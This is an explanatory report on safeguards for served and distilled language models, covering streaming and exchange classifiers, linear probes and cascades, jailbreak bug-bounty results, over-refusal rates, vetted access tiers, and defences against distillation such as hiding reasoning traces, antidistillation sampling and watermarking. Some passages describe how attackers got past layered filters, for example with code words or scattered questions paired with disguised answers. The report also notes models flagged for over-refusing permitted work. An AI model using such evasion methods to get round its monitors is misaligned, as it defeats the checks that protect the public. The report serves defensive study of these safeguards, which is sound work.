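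Both methods can make the answer less faithful to what the user asked. In the web server example, a paraphrase that tidied up one quotation mark could remove the flaw the user wanted to find. A safety instruction can cause a similar problem when the user is a security tester whose client has asked for a working demonstration. A provider can test whether rewriting is worthwhile by running the same jailbreaks and ordinary requests with and without it, then having graders compare the answers with the original prompts.

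Users also object when a provider secretly rewrites their prompts. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with hidden safeguards against its use in developing frontier language models. The company said these would "limit effectiveness" through methods such as prompt modification and steering vectors, which alter a model's internal activity as it runs (quoted in Willison, 2026, a software developer's blog). Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 3,000 of every 10 million requests. Users who aren't told that the provider made an answer worse might spend days looking for the mistake in their own work.

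Within days, after criticism that Fortune (2026) reported, the company replaced the hidden safeguards with a visible switch to a weaker model. Anthropic's explanation, which Willison also quotes, was that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and ready sooner. It called its choice "the wrong tradeoff". The 0.03% estimate covers only how many requests the safeguards would affect, so it is not evidence that rewriting would have worked. A provider that rewrites prompts should at least tell users when it does so, even though this helps attackers somewhat.

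### Checking the answer as the model writes it

The model's own refusals come next, but distillation often weakens them, as the tests of DeepSeek-R1's students showed, so a separate classifier on the answer is especially useful for a student. If the classifier waited for the complete text, the user would wait 20 seconds to see a 1,000-token answer generated at 50 tokens a second. Sharma and colleagues instead built a classifier that rescores the answer after every token and stops it when the score crosses a threshold.

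To train it, they had a label for each complete text but none for the individual words. Their loss for a text of T tokens with label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) is

$$L = \lambda\,L_{\mathrm{NTP}} + \sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_1,\dots,t_k)\big)$$

BCE is the binary cross-entropy, and p is the classifier's estimate, after the first k tokens, of the probability that the whole text will be harmful. L_NTP is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, weighted by λ, which keeps the classifier from drifting too far from its original training. The classifier thus learns to predict from the start of an answer whether the full text is likely to be harmful.

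A classifier that reads only the answer is vulnerable to code words. An attacker can tell the model to call each dangerous chemical by the name of a food, and the answer then looks like a recipe. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt that set up the code. It took 50% more compute to run than the earlier pair of classifiers, because a larger model had to read every answer.

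The researchers reduced the computation needed with a cascade, in which a lightweight check covers all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more intensive one. The first check never refuses anything by itself, so it can raise many false alarms without annoying users. The kind that needs the least computation is a linear probe, which takes numbers the main model has already computed while writing (its activations), multiplies each by a learned weight and adds them up. They estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which concerns Google's models, discusses the same arrangement and cites work in which probes were a stronger defence than language models against attacks written in cipher.

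A probe also has to cope with harmful answers that begin harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word could not stop an answer. In training, they gave each position t a weight that depends on its averaged score z:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{z_s/\tau}}$$

With τ = 1 and scores of −3, −2 and 4 at three positions, the last position gets 99.7% of the weight. If the text is harmful, the probe gets almost no penalty for its low scores on the innocent opening. The confident 4 gets a large penalty if the text is harmless. The provider wants that penalty to be large because a single false alarm cuts off the rest of the answer.

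In the finished system, the probe runs on all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The final score for those exchanges weights the probe's score at 55% and the classifier's at 45%.

Cheap filtering matters more for a distilled model than for a large one. The 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running a model larger than themselves. An 8-billion-parameter classifier that reads every exchange could nearly double the cost of serving an 8-billion-parameter student, canceling much of the saving from distillation. If a probe sends only 5.5% of traffic to the same classifier, the classifier adds about 5% to the cost. The provider has to train a new probe for each student, though, because a probe works only with the activations of the model it was trained on.

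### What the trials found

Sharma and colleagues used HackerOne, a company that runs rewards programmes for finding security flaws, to invite 405 people to attack an early version of their system. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. They tried to get the system to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that got all ten answered. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

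None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report succeeded on more than five. Many of the best attempts exploited the grading more than the classifiers. Some attackers reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, while others got very long answers that happened to include points on the grader's list.

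That early version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would have made it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers, aimed at chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The bug-bounty participants never attacked this version, so the 3,000 hours and the 0.38-point increase come from different systems.

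The 2026 trials tested cost, refusals and resistance to human attackers together. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of eight weapons questions answered in at least half the normal detail.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Compute, compared with separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
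| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The final system faced about 1,736 hours of attacks, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. It uses 3.5% as much compute as the older classifiers. If those classifiers added roughly as much compute as Sharma and colleagues measured, the new system adds less than 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

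The saving in compute is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If the final system were no better than the separate classifiers, 198,000 queries would have revealed 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with still about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The team also changed the questions and rewards partway through the series. Expert attackers outside the rewards programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

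The new design also accounts for only a small part of the fall in refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the older design, which lacked the exchange classifier, the cascade and the probe, had a rate of only 0.073%.

All these attacks concerned weapons of mass destruction, a topic on which a provider can describe forbidden content fairly precisely. A phishing email can look exactly like a real message from a bank, so there is no good reason to expect the same results for fraud or spam.

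### Why most flags are wrong

A refusal rate of 0.1% sounds negligible, but very few requests are harmful to begin with. Suppose an endpoint receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. It stops 95 harmful requests and wrongly flags about 10,000 harmless ones. The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.9\%$$

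Halving the false positive rate to 0.05% raises the share of flags that are right to only 1.9%. For half the flags to be right, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 100,000.

A provider that closed an account after a single flag would therefore punish about a hundred innocent customers for each guilty one. Having a person review all 10,095 flags would also be difficult, taking about 336 hours at two minutes per flag.

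The five harmful requests that get through are a bigger problem than they look because attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. But they will also have set off about 19 flags, which the provider can see in its records. If false positives fall at random, a harmless customer who sends 100 requests has only about a 1 in 6,500 chance of setting off three or more flags, so several flags on one account are much stronger evidence of misuse than one.

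False positives are concentrated among certain users, though. A virologist or a security tester may trigger the filter repeatedly, and an account-level rule would flag them.

### When a second layer helps

If two classifiers each miss 5% of harmful requests, it is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that together they miss 0.25%. That is correct only if their errors are independent. The general rule is

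$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(A \text{ misses}) \times P(B \text{ misses} \mid A \text{ missed})$$

If classifiers A and B each miss 5% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, together they miss 0.25%. If B instead misses 40% of the requests that got past A, together they miss 2%, eight times as many. If B misses all the requests that A misses, together they still miss 5%, so adding B doesn't catch any more harmful requests.

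The second layer also affects harmless users. If either classifier can block a request, wrong flags in the example could rise from 10,000 to nearly 20,000. If both must flag a request to block it and their errors are independent, wrong flags fall to about ten, but the pair misses about ten of the 100 harmful requests instead of five.

In Sharma and colleagues' trial, attacks sampled from participants' prompts succeeded 14% of the time against a model with only its trained refusals. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. If the output classifier alone also let through 14% of attacks, and its errors were independent of the other layers', the final rate would have been about 0.3%. Combining the layers clearly helped, but these three rates aren't enough to determine how independent the layers' errors were.

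Cunningham and colleagues compared how their classifiers ranked about 7,000 exchanges from jailbreak attempts. The probe's rankings agreed less with those of a separate classifier than the rankings of two separate classifiers agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. A likely reason is that the separate classifiers use the text, while the probe uses the main model's internal activity. A provider adding a second layer should therefore prefer one that uses different information from the first.

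Attackers make the layers' failures less independent, however, because they keep only the prompts that get past every layer. Some attacks on Anthropic's earlier system combined a scattered question, which got past the input filter, with a disguised answer, which got past the output filter.

### Refusals, weaker answers and records

When a classifier flags a request, the provider can pass it to a weaker model instead of refusing. Fable 5 usually does this, and the weaker model was originally Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic tuned the filters cautiously at launch and said that they triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. The weaker model may still find the flaws for the user with the web server, and the attacker gets only what they could already have got from that model.

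Sending requests to a weaker model works only if that model lacks the dangerous skill. The provider should test a distilled student on the requests it would receive before using it, even if it seems an obvious choice because it is cheap and already available.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. With this "safety margin," an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only low-risk material. Amazon researchers did this in June, when they got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Their finding led to that month's export directive. Anthropic then tested several weaker models and found they could do the same.

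The company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but the classifier also flagged more harmless coding and debugging requests. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a severity score to help decide which jailbreaks need an urgent response. The draft score is based on how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could find it.

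Later changes to Fable 5's biology filter show how much of the inconvenience to users came from its wide safety margin. The model launched with almost all biology requests blocked, because Anthropic didn't want to delay the whole release for weeks or months while it refined one filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewriting the constitution and retraining the classifier cut biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. Most questions about symptoms or lab results now get through, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.

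According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of the company's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from the cybersecurity filters with the next version, Fable 5.1. Part of the reduction came from Anthropic's decision to let the model look for software flaws. The web server request would probably get a full answer. Requests to build an attack using the flaws, or to search a compiled program for flaws, would still go to a weaker model.

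Even the improved filters lowered the model's performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding work, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, while the same model with looser safeguards scored 60.9%.

A provider can use its records to detect misuse that no single request reveals, such as an attack split into 40 innocent-looking questions. By default, Anthropic keeps data from its most capable models for 30 days for safety monitoring. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* lists the stated purposes as catching new attacks and abuse spread over several requests, and reducing false positives.

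A hospital or bank may be unwilling to leave its data with a provider for a month. For such customers, Anthropic has a system that stores the records on the customer's own cloud servers and runs automated monitoring there. The customer normally does any human review. This protects privacy, but a company could end up investigating its own dishonest employee, and the provider's staff may find it harder to spot one attacker working through several customers.

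### Vetted access

Filters can't distinguish a security tester from a burglar when both send the same words, so providers have begun to collect information about users too. With vetted access, users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked get looser filters or a stronger model.

In the earlier example, suppose 2,000 biologists and security professionals account for 6,000 of the 10,000 wrong flags. Moving them to a looser tier lets the people who most need the model do their work, and it cuts wrong flags on the public tier to 4,000, so the provider can keep strict filters there. But if one of the 2,000 is an attacker, or loses control of their account, far fewer safeguards limit what that account can do with the model.

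Anthropic gives vetted users Mythos, the version of Fable with looser safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can apply for access through the Cyber Verification Program, which also covers some of the company's weaker models, and life scientists can apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval for the life sciences program loosens only the filters for that work, so the filters against hacking stay in place.

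OpenAI's programme for security work is called Trusted Access for Cyber. In April 2026 the company released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses vetted users less often. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to checking who uses them. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

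Individuals must pass a government ID check and other identity checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They must also secure their accounts with a physical key, which makes a stolen password much less useful. Existing members who had not done this by OpenAI's stated deadline of 1 October 2026 would go back to the standard model. Organisations apply separately.

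When reviewing applicants for its Daybreak service, OpenAI also considers their intended use and whether they can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Approved users of its coding app can turn on reduced refusals for particular requests and keep the normal safeguards for the rest. This design is sensible because security testers don't need looser filters for unrelated tasks, such as drafting an invoice.

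These checks matter more as the models improve. OpenAI reported that its Astra model found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a single file. An attacker who passed the vetting for a model like that would gain far more than one who got access to a weak student. For a student that can do little more than write convincing spam, government ID checks probably wouldn't prevent enough misuse to justify requiring them.

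Vetted access leaves out people who have good reasons to use a model but little evidence to support them. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may have no employer to vouch for them, and a student learning security may have no professional record. Location can also limit access. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, only a set of US organisations could use it, although the company said it was working with the US government to include others.

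Biologists and chemists have also had to wait for Anthropic's stronger models. When it announced discounts and credits for research laboratories, the company said that these scientists would be limited to its weaker Opus models for now. Its life sciences programme had only just enrolled its first participants. The filters thus hindered users most in a field where Anthropic itself sees the greatest opportunity for AI to do good.

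### Anthropic's release pause

In June, Anthropic dealt with imperfect filters by making them stricter and releasing the model anyway. By November it no longer thought that was enough. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause delayed some launches.

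This decision is separate from the training delay that Amodei announced in the same essay. That delay moved the start of pretraining for a future model from November to January and did not affect models already on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

The pause is notable because Anthropic has published some of the most detailed evidence that classifiers work. A classifier that misses 5% of harmful requests may be acceptable when each miss reveals only what an attacker could find elsewhere, but it may not be when one answer could contain a working attack on a widely used browser. The provider can compensate by widening the safety margin, but that blocks more harmless requests, and Fable 5's launch had already shown how much overblocking users would have to tolerate.

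In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei argues that whether people can misuse an AI system depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. A developer who accepts this should set a standard for the filters before the student is ready to launch, when there is less commercial pressure to lower it. If the filters fall short, the developer can start with a small group of vetted users and open the endpoint to everyone else later.

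## Preventing customers from distilling the endpoint's outputs

Endpoint filters screen for answers that could help someone do harm, but they do little to stop a customer from collecting harmless answers in bulk to train their own student model. For example, a clear solution to a coding problem passes every misuse check and is also a good training example.

A student trained on those answers has none of the endpoint's account checks, filters or records. It could learn the teacher's refusals only if the copier left them in the training data, and a copier who wants a capable model has little reason to. The filters do keep the copier from getting the most dangerous answers. But a student that gets better at coding from harmless examples may also get better at attacking software.

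### The campaigns Anthropic reported in February 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude. According to Anthropic, which doesn't sell access to Claude in China, the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with the model.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence linking the accounts to the company |
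|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | Request metadata matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use on long tasks | Metadata and infrastructure, with timing that matched the company's product plans |

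The average is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy developer could make in a few days. A limit on each account would therefore have caught little, and Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts instead. It found that hundreds of accounts had sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, and that these prompts all targeted one narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent their requests in coordinated bursts.

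The MiniMax case is the most persuasive. Anthropic detected that campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Outsiders can't check the attributions because Anthropic did not publish the metadata, though it says other companies saw the same actors in some cases. The records are also better evidence of what the three companies collected than of what they trained on. For example, a laboratory might use Claude to grade answers in an experiment and never train a released model on the results.

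In June, Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, reported on a campaign that Anthropic blamed on operators linked to Alibaba and that was bigger than the three February campaigns combined. In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt, first seen in early July, to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The operators worked through the models' ordinary interface, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database, so guarding the weights and servers more closely would not have stopped them.

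### Detecting coordinated accounts and verifying identity

CNAS sorts the clues to a distillation campaign into four kinds: what the prompts ask for, who holds the account, where the requests come from, and how the account behaves over time. A provider can usually see all of them on its own endpoint, but may see very few when it sells the model through a cloud platform. Amazon Web Services, for example, promises customers that it won't share their prompts and outputs with the companies that made the models.

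Companies could combine their records, but CNAS says uncertainty about US law slows this down. Companies worry about antitrust rules and the Stored Communications Act, which restricts when a provider may disclose customers' messages and records. CNAS wants official guidance on both, and a shared database of hashes, which are short codes computed from the text of prompts. Two companies with matching hashes would know they had received the same prompt without showing it to each other. The Frontier Model Forum could run the database, though xAI, a large American developer, was not a member when CNAS made the proposal in June.

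Detection can also flag honest customers. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) points out that every common distillation method has harmless uses. A school-software company that has a model mark 50,000 essays and explain each mark produces much the same traffic as someone collecting grades to train another model. A provider would need to look at who the customer is, and perhaps ask about the traffic, before closing the account.

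Identity checks make it more expensive to replace a banned account. If a copier needs 24,000 accounts, a stricter check that raises the cost of setting up each one from $1 to $50 increases the total from $24,000 to $1.2 million (these prices are invented). In February, Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters exploited most often. Genuine students and small companies must pass the same checks. Toner (2026), in testimony for the US Senate Judiciary Committee, describes this as a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping products easy to use.

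A provider whose only model is a weak student probably doesn't need strict identity checks to prevent copying, because a copier would rather learn from a stronger teacher. That could change if the strongest models became much harder to copy than the student.

### Hiding or summarising the reasoning

Customers who try to distill a model particularly want its reasoning traces, because a trace shows how the model reached its answer. Providers therefore often hide the trace or show only a summary.

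Anthropic tested how much summarising reasoning traces weakens distillation, 许 reported in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A student trained on the full traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, while a student trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%. In OpenAI's tests on coding and defensive security work, students trained on exact traces also did better than those trained on summaries, according to O'Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. OpenAI measured this after a small amount of reinforcement learning as well as fine-tuning.

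A student still learns a lot from summaries. The share of the benefit lost by training on summaries instead of full traces depends on the student's score before distillation. If Anthropic's student had started at 60%, full traces would have added 20.4 points and summaries 11.8, more than half as much.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new defences had cut the amount of data copiers harvested by around 90 to 99%. This figure refers to reasoning tokens. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the company as saying that copiers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer of them than before.

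Some of the new defences restrict what developers can do with a conversation, as Anthropic's support page *Preserved thinking* explains. Developers receive Claude's reasoning in encrypted form, and their software sends it back with each new message so that the model can continue from where it stopped. Anthropic's servers now check that the earlier messages, tools and standing instructions haven't changed since the model produced the reasoning. If any of them have, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to have the reasoning dropped, in which case the model continues without it.

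The rule covers every API account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1 and the Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 models, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic found the most abuse among new accounts. On several models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse it.

Anthropic also stops older models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. A similar restriction matters to a company that serves a distilled student alongside its teacher. If the student can read the teacher's hidden reasoning, only the student's safeguards protect that reasoning, and they may be weaker than the teacher's.

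A classifier blocks attempts to extract reasoning and, according to 许, wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests. Accounts that keep trying get tighter usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for requests blocked by safeguards with a false positive rate below 0.1%. The company says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

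### What the restrictions cost, and what the figures leave out

Honest developers edit conversations for many reasons, such as shortening a long history to save money, inserting a reminder, or giving the model a new tool partway through a task. Anthropic has built approved ways to do these things, but developers have to update their software to use them. Developers can avoid the error by dropping the reasoning, but the model may then write many more tokens, which they pay for. If they are also charged for blocked requests, then at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a developer who sends 50,000 harmless requests a day would pay for about 50 that got no answer.

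Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away copiers' traffic, which amounted to trillions of tokens. It wants other providers to adopt similar defences, since copiers can otherwise move to a less protected model. But providers have only a weak incentive to adopt them, because copiers are also paying customers.

All these figures come from Anthropic, and they count only extracted reasoning, including the 99% reduction. They exclude student models trained on final answers, companies that use Claude to grade another model's work, as DeepSeek had done, and campaigns that Anthropic failed to detect. The defences had also not yet been tested against methods that copiers might develop in response. Anthropic had resumed charging for blocked requests less than three weeks before it published the results, and older accounts could still edit conversations on Fable 5.1.

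OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. In the company's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. The difference matters because a copier needs many reasoning traces. At those rates, a million attempts would yield about 540,000 traces from GPT-6 Astra, close to the roughly 600,000 reasoning samples used to train DeepSeek-R1's students, but only 2,000 from GPT-6.2 Astra. That many attempts would also set off many alarms. However, OpenAI chose the attacks in its test, and a new method could do better.

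O'Shei objects that customers pay for these reasoning tokens and need them. When a model works through a long task by itself, the first sign that it has stopped following instructions often appears in its reasoning. A customer who can't read the reasoning may notice the problem only after the model has deleted something. Summaries help a little. The provider can still monitor the full trace, but it usually knows less than the customer about what the model was supposed to do. Hiding the reasoning therefore protects against copying but makes this kind of failure harder to catch.

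### A controlled comparison of defences

In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested nine versions of the defences that change an answer before the customer gets it. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 10,000 prompts on maths, coding and general subjects. Jiang then applied each defence to the same answers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the result. Differences between the fine-tuned models should therefore come mainly from the defences.

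One defence removed the working from the endpoint's answers and left only the final answer. A student trained on these outputs scored 31.4% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 67.8% for a student trained on the unaltered answers. This was the only large effect in the study, which evaluated nine defences on three tests. The other 26 of the 27 results were within about 7% of the undefended score.

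Removing the reasoning did not protect coding, where the student scored slightly higher than without the defence. This is probably because a finished program shows much of the reasoning behind it, while an answer like "42" shows none. The result seems to conflict with Anthropic's SWE-bench result, but Jiang's test involves writing short Python functions, while SWE-bench involves finding and fixing a fault in a large codebase. The final fix doesn't show the search that led to it, so hiding the reasoning probably protects long coding tasks better than short ones.

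Paraphrasing the answers hardly helped. With the heaviest paraphrasing, the student scored 69.4% in maths, slightly higher than a student trained without this defence. The paraphrasing model was a copy of the student's starting model, which may have made the answers easier for the student to learn from. A different paraphraser might protect somewhat better, but there is little reason to expect a large improvement, because a correct paraphrase still contains the method.

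Jiang also replaced some answers with wrong ones. When 30% were wrong, the student's conversation score fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, but its maths and coding held up. The provider can't use this defence on everyone, since nearly a third of honest customers' answers would be wrong too. Using it only on suspicious accounts would still harm customers the provider wrongly suspected, and customers object when a provider secretly makes answers worse, as they did with the hidden safeguards that Anthropic withdrew in June.

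The study used the simplest possible copier, who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Jiang points out that a more careful copier could only do better, so a defence that fails against this one is unlikely to work against others. The benefit of the one defence that succeeded is less certain. The student was a capable model before distillation, and training on bare answers may have taught it to skip steps it used to work through. Some of the 36-point drop could therefore be damage to an existing skill, which a copier could avoid by discarding the data. The provider would still have kept its methods private, but the benefit would be smaller than 36 points.

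### Antidistillation sampling

In 2025, Savani, Trockman and colleagues proposed a subtler way to alter outputs, called antidistillation sampling. The provider leaves the reasoning visible but changes how the teacher picks each token, so that the text is still useful to a reader and worse for training a student. If p(x) is the teacher's probability for a candidate token x, the provider picks tokens with probability

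$$q(x) \propto p(x)^{1/T}\, e^{k\,d(x)}$$

T is the temperature, d(x) estimates how much a student's errors would increase if it trained on token x, and k sets the strength of the defence. Suppose T = 1 and the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4. If d is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, and k = 0.5, the second token's probability rises to about 0.52. A token with a probability of 0.001 would still be very unlikely after the same boost, so at moderate strength the method mostly affects the choice between tokens that were already fairly likely under the teacher.

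The provider doesn't know which student the copier will train, so it estimates d(x) with a proxy model. It makes a second version of the proxy by shifting the weights slightly in the direction that makes it worse at some task, such as maths. If the worse version assigns a token a higher probability than the normal version does, d(x) is positive, because training on that token would push a student in the same direction.

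In the original maths experiments, students trained on these traces did much worse than students trained on ordinary ones, but the teacher lost some accuracy. The defence also takes more computing power, because both versions of the proxy have to run for every token. With a 3-billion-parameter proxy, this would add about 75% to the computing needed to serve an 8-billion-parameter student. The percentage increase would be much smaller for a large teacher.

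The original experiments tested students straight after distillation, but Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) found in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that some defences that look effective at that point fail once the student is trained further. They conclude that a defence is probably ineffective if it leaves enough information to reconstruct the reasoning approximately. This seems to apply to antidistillation sampling, which leaves the whole trace readable. OpenAI found that exact traces were better than summaries even after some reinforcement learning, which is a reason not to dismiss every defence, but it used only a little reinforcement learning.

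*DistillGuard* doesn't compare antidistillation sampling with removing the reasoning trace, because Jiang left out methods that change how the teacher picks tokens. Until someone tests both against students that get extensive further training, providers have better evidence for removing the trace.

### Watermarking

A watermark may help the provider prove that someone copied the model, though it doesn't make copying harder. In a scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, software uses the preceding text and a secret key to sort the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured tokens, then makes the favoured ones slightly more likely. Readers won't notice the change, but a student model trained on a lot of this text may pick up a faint version of the same preference.

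Suppose the software favours half the vocabulary at each step. If n tokens of the suspected student's text include g favoured ones, the provider can calculate

$$z = \frac{g - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

The z-score measures how far the count of favoured tokens is from what chance would produce. If 51% of the tokens are favoured, 1,000 tokens give a z of only 0.6, which could easily be chance. At the same percentage, 100,000 tokens give a z of 6.3, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion tests. This calculation assumes the tokens are independent, so the provider would have to discard repeated phrases before counting.

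Such a result could support a lawsuit, or help officials identify a copier if H.R. 8283 becomes law. But the provider needs text from the finished student model to get it, and by then the copier may already have published the weights. Jiang suggests that watermarking might be a sturdier defence but did not test it, so its value against a real copier is unclear.

### Does copying explain rivals' progress?

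Anthropic said in February that the three Chinese laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, who also attributes part of Chinese models' rapid progress to copying.

CNAS makes the fullest case for this view. It argues that these companies are skilled and in a very competitive market, so putting so much effort into copying for no benefit would be a remarkable mistake. It also cites comments by Chinese researchers and engineers, a limited measurement by Epoch AI in which distillation improved a model's benchmark scores, and China's relatively small industry for expert-made training data.

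Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, is more sceptical. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, he calls the likely effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges on its next major model negligible. He takes the campaigns by Moonshot and MiniMax more seriously. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimates that they collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them. That is enough to make a real difference, since his own institute fine-tuned its Olmo 3 model on about 20 billion tokens.

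Even so, Lambert doubts that copying is a crucial factor. Researchers often find that a teacher's outputs unexpectedly make a student worse, and using them well takes skill. The best models also now depend on large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which the student learns from its own attempts, and a company can't replace those attempts with text from Claude.

CNAS partly answers this by arguing that a strong teacher can grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, and that a student that has already learned from good examples can attempt harder problems. DeepSeek's use of Claude as a grader fits this account. But the copying company still needs the chips and expertise to run the training, so distillation may speed up a strong laboratory without making a weak one competitive.

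But CNAS overstates the volume of data. It says Lambert's total, even divided among the three companies, would exceed the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek-R1 "by orders of magnitude". Epoch AI estimated that data at 6.4 billion tokens. An equal three-way split would give each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, or about 8 to 21 times as much. The actual split was far from equal, and by Lambert's method DeepSeek's share was only 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than the fine-tuning data for R1. That much data could still help with a narrow skill, since the models distilled from R1 learned a great deal from 800,000 samples.

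Nobody has measured the overall effect. CNAS acknowledges that measuring it directly would mean training the same large model twice, with and without the copied data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders don't have. Both sides also have an interest in the answer. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and cites the campaigns to argue for tighter controls on chip exports. Lambert relies on synthetic data from other models to build open models.

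### The case of Kimi K3

It is hard to tell how much of a model's ability came from copying. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips covered by US export controls. If both allegations are true, it is harder to separate the effect of copying on Kimi K3 from that of computing power.

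The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's test results fit the accusation. The model did well on general benchmarks but was far behind the best US models at attacking software. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a training set made of Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming and few working attacks. If this is right, it strengthens the case for gating, because misuse filters would also limit what a copy learns.

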